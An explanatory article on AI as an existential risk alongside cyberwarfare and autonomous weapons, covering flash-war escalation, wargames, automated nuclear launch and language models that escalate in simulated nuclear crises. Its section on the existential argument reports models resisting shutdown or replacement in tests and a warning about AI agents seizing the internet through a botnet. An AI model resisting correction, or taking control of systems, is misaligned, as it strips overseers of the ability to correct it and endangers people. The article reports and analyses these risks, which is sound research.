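# Artificial Intelligence, Cyberwarfare and Autonomous Weapons as an Existential Risk

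## What do the terms mean, and why are the three dangers discussed together?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who warn of it often also discuss cyberwarfare, in which states attack one another through computers, and autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a person's help. The three overlap because similar software can write code, break into networks and steer drones. But they differ greatly in cause and scale, and much of the confusion about them comes from imprecise use of the terms.

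### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is a clear example. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, because humanity would survive but never regain its potential.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover, such as a pandemic that killed one person in ten. Some writers use a much lower threshold. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites a scale with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at its lower end and large asteroid strikes higher up. The tsunami killed roughly 230,000 people, about one for every 35,000 now alive, so a disaster can be "catastrophic" on this scale and still be far from existential.

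Cyberwarfare is the use of computer operations by states to disrupt, damage or coerce an adversary, as when one government's hackers switch off another country's electricity during a crisis. Crime is separate, even when the technique is identical. ZDNET's *What is cyberwar?* explains that thieves who crash a bank's computers while trying to steal money are not waging war, even if they come from a rival country. State-backed hackers who crash the same computers to destabilise the rival's economy might well be. Spying is also separate, because an attack has to disturb something. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call spying by computer cyberexploitation and point out that the best exploitation is one the user never notices.

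Lawyers sometimes define the term more broadly. Solis (2014), in *Cyber Warfare*, includes defence and deterrence as well as attack. He also observes that the word "cyber" does not appear in the 1949 Geneva Conventions or their 1977 protocols, so the best-known treaties on the conduct of war do not define the term.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a small aircraft that circles over a battlefield, searches for enemy radar and dives on any it finds. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and chooses the target does not qualify. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. For example, a program might sift satellite images and give a commander a ranked list of suspected missile launchers. The commander's decision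 may be only a formality if there are just ten seconds to consider each entry.

Military writers describe a person's role in such decisions by their position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. If a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles has a human in the loop, it cannot fire until a sailor approves each shot. With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself while a sailor watches and can interrupt it. With a human out of the loop, no sailor takes part in the firing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026), a forecast of the conditions in which British forces may have to fight, adds "human-starting-the-loop", which apparently means that a person sets the process going and then steps back. It predicts that forces will move in that direction if AI verifiably outperforms people, and in some circumstances will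 take the human out altogether.

"Operator" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because writers use it for a person, a military unit or a state. The operator of a ship's gun could be the sailor who supervises it, the ship's company that deploys it or the government that sent the ship to sea. The objection that the danger lies with the operators of AI and not with AI itself therefore means different things depending on whether it blames a tired sailor or a government.

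### The argument that AI could end humanity

The basic argument is that AI could threaten human survival without war or malice. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something its makers did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Being switched off or altered would make almost any goal harder to reach, so a system that can plan has a reason to resist correction. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, it could succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard example in 2003: an advanced AI instructed to make as many paper clips as possible could turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper clip factories. Dubber and Lazar describe the outcome as "catastrophically indifferent to our survival".

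Critics dispute the claim that an AI would resist being shut down. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that machines will have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation unless somebody programs it in. Defenders reply that a machine doesn't need such a desire, because staying switched on is useful for nearly every other purpose. They can also point to tests that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, in which some models disobeyed direct commands to prevent their shutdown or replacement. The tests are evidence that this behaviour can occur, but they leave open the much larger question of whether any system could succeed against people determined to stop it.

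### Four links with cyberwarfare

A misaligned AI could use hacking to act on the physical world without a body. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months through a botnet, a large network of computers infected with malware. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) reports the warning, with potential damage in the billions of dollars, far short of extinction.

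People can also use AI to attack one another, even if the AI works as intended. In *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Lee (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker group that targeted about 50 organisations worldwide. A lead AI agent split each job into smaller tasks and assigned them to sub-agents, and the group found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment within a month.

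Cyber operations might also trigger a war between nuclear powers. The National Academies warn in *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics* that a state that discovers foreign code in its networks may be unable to tell whether the code is meant for spying or for an attack. The state may then act on the wrong guess. The danger is greater if the network serves nuclear forces, or if automated systems respond before anyone has investigated.

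States also face pressure to race each other. The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (*GST 7*, 2024) predicts that those who rely purely on defence in cyberspace will be at a disadvantage. If governments believe this, each has a reason to build offensive systems quickly and test them less, even if it would rather nobody built them. Researchers call this structural risk, meaning danger that comes from the incentives and interactions of several actors, without malice or malfunction in any one of them.

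Only the first of the four routes requires an AI that is out of its makers' control. The others are possible with software that remains under control. In the route through nuclear war, computers would trigger the war, but nearly all of the destructive power would come from the warheads. Someone who finds the paper clip story absurd can therefore still worry about AI and cyberwarfare, and someone who accepts it need not think that cyberwarfare is how the end would come. The same four routes apply to autonomous weapons with small changes, though drones, unlike code, need factories and fuel.

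### How the link entered public debate

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and killer robots had been a staple of science fiction since the 1920s. The modern pairing of AI weapons with fears for humanity's future owes a lot to two open letters published in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. The first, in January, called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The second, in July, was about autonomous weapons. AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

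The July signers defined autonomous weapons much as above and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable, and that the weapons would become as cheap and widespread as Kalashnikov rifles because they need no rare materials. The signers feared the weapons would be used to assassinate people, subdue populations and kill chosen ethnic groups, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not argue that the weapons could wipe out humanity. If readers got that impression, it was most likely because the same institute and some of the same famous people backed both letters.

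The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, is about extinction. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signers ask the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison and does not mention cyberattacks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, separately listed cyberattacks and weaponization, along with bias and misinformation, as urgent risks from AI that societies could manage at the same time as the risk of extinction. Critics complained that the statement drew attention away from known harms of this kind. Both sides treated cyberattacks and extinction as separate issues.

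By September 2026 the press was discussing the three dangers together. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", and Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. On 9 September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided experts' worries into two broad paths: people weaponizing extremely powerful AI, and people losing control of it. On 17 September, Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry think extinction could come within the decade.

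Lee, writing in Singapore's *Straits Times* on 20 September, went furthest in merging the lists, naming bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, mass disinformation and advanced weaponry as "four existential threats". The cases Lee gives under those headings are not on that scale. In one, an attacker used commercial AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. The breach was serious, but it did not threaten human survival, and it may not count as cyberwarfare, since Lee gives no sign that a state was behind it.

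Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press were more careful in their survey *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), which ABC News ran on 23 September. They cite researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards in command and control systems, but that this could change if AI entered the decision chain or gained unauthorized access. Ortutay and Chan report that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups who use AI to wipe out their adversaries. They also quote a sceptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who thinks the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies to recruit. Even Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". These articles may feature hacked power stations and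 drone swarms so heavily because readers can picture them.

### "Existential" in the language of defence

Defence officials use "existential" even more loosely, usually for a threat to a state's survival or its ability to function. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote of existential cyberattacks, meaning attacks severe enough that a government might lose control of its country, though the rest of the world would survive. Officials have long used dramatic language about hacking. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* that the US defence secretary Leon Panetta once warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", and notes that catastrophes on that scale have not happened.

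A headline can call a danger "existential" when the quotation supporting it describes something milder. In a British example, the technology site The Stack ran an article headlined *AI cyberattacks will wreak "existential" damage, Ministry of Defence warns*, with a photograph of a 1953 nuclear test. The supporting quotation is about future offensive cyber actions and "significant collateral damage". It is shortened from page 311 of *GST 7*, which the Ministry of Defence published on 27 September 2024.

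In the original paragraph, the ministry's analysts mention neither AI nor existential damage. They write that the collateral damage from offensive cyber actions "with insufficient technical precision" could be almost impossible to calculate. The shortened version omits the qualification about precision. Because only a few states can mount large and precise cyber operations, the analysts expect a trend towards low-level sabotage and influence operations over the next three decades. They were worried about a clumsy attack by a state that spreads further than anyone intended. *GST 7* is also a work of foresight, and it states on its opening page that its findings do not represent official policy.

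The ministry does use the word "existential" in *Future Operating Environments 2040*, which suggests that "pressing existential challenges" may drive rival powers to cooperate but does not name those challenges.

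## How does escalation by machines differ from escalation by people?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Cold War strategists pictured it as a ladder, and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) still uses that image, in which a state can climb by fighting harder or by spreading the fight to new places. What counts as escalation depends partly on the rival, because a government that believes its opponent has crossed a line will respond to that, whatever the opponent meant. It therefore helps to ask separately whether anyone intended the conflict to grow and whether a person chose the step that made it grow.

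### Intention and choice

Escalation is deliberate when leaders want to raise the stakes, for instance by bombing a port to make a rival back down. It is inadvertent when someone acts on purpose but doesn't expect the rival to see the action as escalation. It is accidental when nobody in charge intended the action, because a machine broke down, a sensor gave a false alarm or a junior officer acted without orders. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, also lists catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two others against each other.

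These labels apply whether a person or a machine took the step. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, describes a scenario in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). Around 2030, Russia has invaded the Baltics, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous drones against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow could see it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which rely on the same networks. Russian leaders might then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can. That escalation would be inadvertent, and it would be human-directed because people picked the targets and launched the swarms, even though machines did the flying and shooting.

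People can also escalate by accident when no software is involved. Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorisation, and the United States came close to bombing the island's air defences in response.

| | A person chooses the step | A machine takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A president orders air strikes to force a rival to withdraw | A system retaliates by itself, as the leader who activated it intended |
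| Inadvertent | A general bombs air defences without realising that they also protect nuclear forces | Drones attack during a lull that the enemy meant as a peace signal |
| Accidental | A local commander shoots down an aircraft without permission | A sensor mistakes sunlight for a missile launch and the system fires |

The right-hand column describes autonomous escalation. People still play a part in it, since they wrote the rules and switched the system on, but they used their judgement in advance, about situations they could only imagine. The local commander in the left-hand column may judge badly, but can at least see the actual situation.

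### How a flash war could start

A flash war is a conflict that escalates through interactions between machines faster than people can intervene. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer illustrate this with a hypothetical political crisis, so severe that both sides think war may break out, and both have swarms of armed drones operating close together.

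Escalation by machines can begin with a misread signal, such as a glint of sunlight that a swarm's sensors mistake for a rocket's flame, a sudden turn by the other side's drones, or a failed component. The software has a fraction of a second to respond. It can evade, or it can shoot first because drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire. Programmers decided which it would do long before the crisis, and the swarm fires if they chose to have it shoot first.

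The rival's sensors now detect real shots, and its software correctly classifies them as an attack and responds under its own rules. The fighting can then escalate without any further malfunction, because each response gives the other side real evidence of hostility, even though the exchange began with an error.

A human supervisor could in principle stop the escalation, but Altmann and Sauer estimate that keeping a person involved adds up to a few seconds for communication and a few minutes for thought. If the swarms trade fire every second or two, the battle will be over before the supervisor can decide. An officer who is formally "on the loop", with the power to interrupt, may therefore have no chance to use it.

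An army can test its own swarm thoroughly, but it cannot test how that swarm would interact with a rival's, because the rival's software is secret. Altmann and Sauer therefore think the outcome of such an encounter would be unpredictable. They give the example of two Amazon sellers whose pricing algorithms reacted to each other in April 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million, a price neither seller wanted. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed and stepped in.

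Competition also gives states a reason to give up the safeguard of human review. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

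Altmann and Sauer state that this mechanism requires autonomous forces on both sides. A swarm can also fight at machine speed only until it runs out of ammunition, and someone must normally order in the next wave. The first few minutes of a flash war might therefore end with many drones destroyed and both governments deciding what to do next. Laird worries that a leader who has just lost part of a force in minutes, and who fears losing the rest as quickly, would have a strong reason to strike hard and early, continuing an escalation that machines had started.

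### The stock-market comparison

The term "flash war" comes from finance. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, used it in an article for *Foreign Policy*. He wrote that markets have circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe (excerpted in CNAS, 2018). He raised the same worry in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, pointing out that people can't intervene in trades that take milliseconds.

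The model for escalation by machines is the crash of 6 May 2010, when automated high-frequency trading helped to send American share prices into a sudden collapse. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, put the loss at around a trillion dollars within minutes, after which the market recovered. According to Altmann and Sauer, circuit breakers suspended the high-speed trading. Exchanges added breakers for individual stocks only after the crash, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

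Much of the comparison between automated trading and automated warfare is sound. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret from one another, as armies do, and the danger in trading came from programs interacting too fast for anyone to follow.

The comparison with stock-market circuit breakers fails because nobody has the authority to halt two hostile armies. An exchange can stop every trader on it at the same moment, so no firm loses by stopping. Either army could build a circuit breaker into its own swarm, but if it alone pauses, it may lose the swarm. Military losses, such as a sunken ship, are also harder to reverse than a fall in share prices, which can recover within the hour.

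Rivals could still agree on partial substitutes for a referee. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, reports that he considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but circuit breakers vital. CNAS ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution about American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific, then recommended that Washington take the lead in writing rules to keep the vehicles from colliding, Breaking Defense reports. Such rules would reduce the number of ambiguous encounters.

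The comparison probably fits cyberwarfare better than drones. Code needs no fuel and doesn't have to fly to its target, and according to Rodriguez's summary, cyber operations already move at machine speed. For physical weapons, the case for a flash war still rests on reasoning and analogies with markets rather than on an actual case.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from error. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates of rival swarms.

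Suppose two forces confront each other, and every exchange between them carries a 1% chance of a wrong escalation, meaning an attack that the facts did not justify. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in *n* exchanges is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of an error in each exchange. Machines that respond every two seconds get through 300 exchanges in ten minutes. With *p* at 1%, their chance of at least one wrong escalation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Human staffs who respond twice a day get through six exchanges in three days, and their chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The machines have judged each exchange exactly as well as the people. They have simply had fifty times as many opportunities to get it wrong.

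If the machines are more reliable than the people, with an error rate of 0.01%, their figure falls to about 3%, roughly half the human one. The two figures are equal when the machines' error rate is about 0.02%, because the machines are then fifty times as reliable per exchange but go through fifty times as many exchanges. Whether automation makes a crisis more dangerous therefore depends on reliability as well as speed. Reliability could make up for the added speed, but it would have to be high, and engineers would have to demonstrate it against an opponent they cannot test against.

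Assuming independent errors is misleading because copies of the same software tend to fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the low evening sun fools the sensors, and they are either fooled every time or never. The chance of at least one wrong escalation is then only 1%, far below the 95% for independent errors, but if the sensors are fooled, the whole swarm misfires at once and repeatedly.

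One unjustified attack also raises the chance of further escalation above 1%, because the next exchange starts with real damage and a grievance. And an enemy who discovers what fools the sensors can cause the error on purpose.

The formula counts wrong escalations but leaves out the chance to correct one before it leads to war, which is probably its most important omission. The human staffs in the example have about twelve hours between exchanges to check the radar records, telephone the other capital or apologise, while the machines have two seconds. Even if both are equally likely to make a first mistake, the faster system leaves less time to recover from it.

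### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports on a wargame, an exercise in which people play the decision-makers on each side of an imagined conflict. According to Wong in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counter its power, and everyone had AI and autonomous forces. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed.

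According to an account of the moves from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think-tank, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

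Next, the Chinese AI ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move confused the American players, who saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

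Those were the first deaths, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that." China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. Had play continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But speed plays little apparent part in the Sasakawa account, where the turning points are a machine-chosen blockade that the other side couldn't interpret, attacks on uncrewed craft that may have seemed low-stakes, and a decision by people to kill a crew. The game seems to be better evidence for misunderstanding between people and machines than for a flash war in the strict sense.

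In RAND's wargame, Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the line of fire. RAND considers this the less escalatory arrangement because people can hold back and the loss of a machine creates less pressure for revenge. China left many decisions to AI while its crews remained exposed. But China also kept the initiative throughout and largely determined when the conflict escalated. A government that considered only this result might conclude that restraint is a disadvantage.

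The players also signaled resolve by changing the autonomy settings on their systems. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird writes that if one side slows its attacks to make room for diplomacy, weapons whose software exploits every tactical opening may treat the lull as a chance to advance. If that side moves forces forward to show resolve, the same software may classify this as preparation for an imminent attack.

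RAND calls the study exploratory, and it covers only conventional crises. It used a single game, whose course depended on who was playing. There was no comparison game in which the same countries had only crewed forces, so the study can't show how much of the escalation would have happened anyway.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Lin-Greenberg's wargames did make that kind of comparison, and their results suggest the opposite. He started from the puzzle of why Russia responded so differently to two losses. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

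Lin-Greenberg thinks drones can limit escalation, an idea he calls remote-controlled restraint. Losing a drone does less damage to a state's forces and reputation than losing a crewed aircraft, so its leaders have less practical reason to retaliate. It also causes less anger, and angry people take greater risks.

To test the idea, he recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between the fictional countries of Dakastan, a US ally, and neighbouring Katunia. In every version, Katunian forces shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

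All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as public condemnation, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. Where people had died, a US Army colonel said "the gloves are off," according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019).

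Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven teams are too few for statistical inference. Still, all three teams with a dead crew chose strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes regardless, the chance that they would be exactly those three was 1 in 35. His survey experiments on military officers supported the same conclusion, and real cases fit it too. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

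These findings apply only partly to autonomous weapons. A person pilots a Predator remotely, so the experiment tested the effect of removing the crew from the aircraft, not of removing human decisions. The games also used a script instead of a live opponent, so the two sides could not keep escalating in response to each other. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, and one of his drone teams threatened to retaliate with force against any future attack.

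A more basic objection is that machines may make incidents more frequent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that when machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's people die in an offensive war, so the war loses less political support. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between evenly matched powers, any of which could grow. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones can make leaders more willing to use force, but his argument is about what happens afterwards. He told MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that in many cases where states use drones, "we don't see that escalation".

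Both claims can be true. If uncrewed weapons halved the chance that an incident escalated but tripled the number of incidents, the number of escalations would rise by 50 percent. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect. Both appeared in the RAND game, where the players tolerated attacks on machines for several moves, but those same attacks led them to the submarine.

### Panic, patience and the Petrov case

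Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines don't overreact, because they feel neither fear nor stress. They add that machines have no instinct for self-preservation, so an autonomous vehicle could wait to be hit before firing back, which would be hard for a frightened soldier to do. Altmann and Sauer report this argument without endorsing it.

Engineers could build machines this patient, but someone has to program the patience in. In the crowded situation that Altmann and Sauer describe, weapons that don't fire first may be destroyed, which gives an army a strong reason to program them to fire quickly. A machine also lacks the fear that makes people hesitate before doing something terrible.

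The best-known example of such hesitation occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that American nuclear missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz note that if he had reported it, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation. The leadership might also have doubted the warning, as he did.

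Both superpowers received several false indications of nuclear attack, including the one Petrov handled. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes that someone had accidentally fed into a warning system. Altmann and Sauer write that human reasoning led to restraint in all of these cases. They attribute this partly to time, since missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours, so officers could check twice.

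This record is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. If somebody had failed to hold back, few people might have survived to record it, so the known cases were bound to look good. People also have a poor record in other kinds of crisis. The officers who fired in Cuba in 1962 brought a nuclear crisis closer to war, and President Kennedy said that if the Soviets fired on more American aircraft, the United States should bomb the missile sites. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States responded with a massive mobilisation. Lin-Greenberg's officers recommended air strikes after only half an hour, even though the crew involved was imaginary.

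The Cuban case also suggests that people acted slowly enough for others to intervene, which a swarm would not. Soviet officers made the mistake and American leaders were ready to compound it, but other people could still prevent the next step. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, reportedly used a veiled threat of strikes to push forward the negotiations that ended the crisis. Human control protected the world more through delay than through any one person's wisdom, because the delay gave a second or third person the chance to object.

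Leaving a person in place may not preserve this protection. People tend to trust computers too much, which researchers call automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that the next officer in Petrov's position may believe the machine.

### Giving up control on purpose

One possible reason for a government to hand nuclear decisions to a computer is that the loss of control is itself useful as a threat. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) examined this idea in *Out of the Loop*, which first circulated in May 2025 and was published in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

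Their theory starts from the problem that a nuclear-armed rival may not believe a state's threat to attack it with nuclear weapons, because the attack would invite the state's own destruction. Strategists compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that only they can swerve. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because it would not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone had programmed it to.

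The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who made the final decision. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a fully automated version could help an aggressor.

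British respondents were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected the intervention. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the order was real.

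The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more reluctant to intervene, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11% of the other group. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, participants again found the automated threat more believable, but there was no statistically significant effect on their willingness to back down.

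The third experiment, in October 2024, put both versions to 117 Members of Parliament, and the pattern reversed. The MPs thought Russian nuclear use equally likely either way, at about 39%, but their support for intervention was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. After seeing the results, Schwartz and Horowitz speculated that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought it easier to justify retreat to voters.

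So automation seems to add something to a nuclear threat, but what it adds differed across the three experiments. Respondents also didn't have to judge whether the automated system existed, which would be the hardest question for a real government. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects modest and admit that a state would struggle to prove it had automated its launch decision. It would be unlikely to share the source code, and if the threat works, a state has a strong incentive to bluff. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported intervention, whichever threat they read about.

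A launch under such a system would be autonomous escalation, because no person would choose it at the time. But people would have to design the system and deliberately switch it on. To gain credibility, they would give up the pause that Petrov used, though depending on the design they might be able to override the system.

Some governments have ruled out leaving nuclear decisions to machines, at least on paper. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year that calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and a similar understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024. Britain and France have also made some form of public commitment, but Russia has not.

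## How do AI models behave in simulated international crises?

A drone swarm follows rules that engineers wrote before the crisis began. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are more flexible and harder to predict. They learn from large amounts of text and can give advice on almost any situation, including a nuclear crisis. American national security agencies have begun to use them, and developers are working on versions that would help senior officials plan for emergencies and draft possible responses. A person would still make the decision, but a president given five options, two of them nuclear, may decide differently from one given five non-nuclear options. Researchers have therefore tested the models in simulated crises to see which actions they choose.

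### The experiments of 2024

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design and rebuild part of it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each game, a single model played eight imaginary nations, each with its own history and aims, over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarized the consequences, which became the starting point for the next day. Some games began in a neutral world, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. Rivera's team ran each scenario ten times with each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2-Chat.

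All five models escalated early on, whatever the starting point, and none had de-escalated by the end. They tended to enter arms races with each other, and in rare cases a game ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. GPT-4, which had that training, escalated less, so the training probably reduces escalation.

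*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The options they could choose from did not include nuclear weapons. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

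Developers have since replaced all of these models, most of them several times. The 2024 results are useful mainly as a historical record and a source of methods for testing newer systems.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026, and the experiment it describes made headlines. Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had better technology and far more warheads, while Beta had the larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

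On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 escalated from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

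The side that escalated further on a turn gained "territory" in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also built in accidents. Once a side took nuclear-level actions, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace that side's choice with one up to three steps higher. Only that side was told that the move was an accident.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each of four levels of escalation. A game between a model and itself counts as two. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, and strategic attacks are aimed at the enemy's homeland and cities.

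| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

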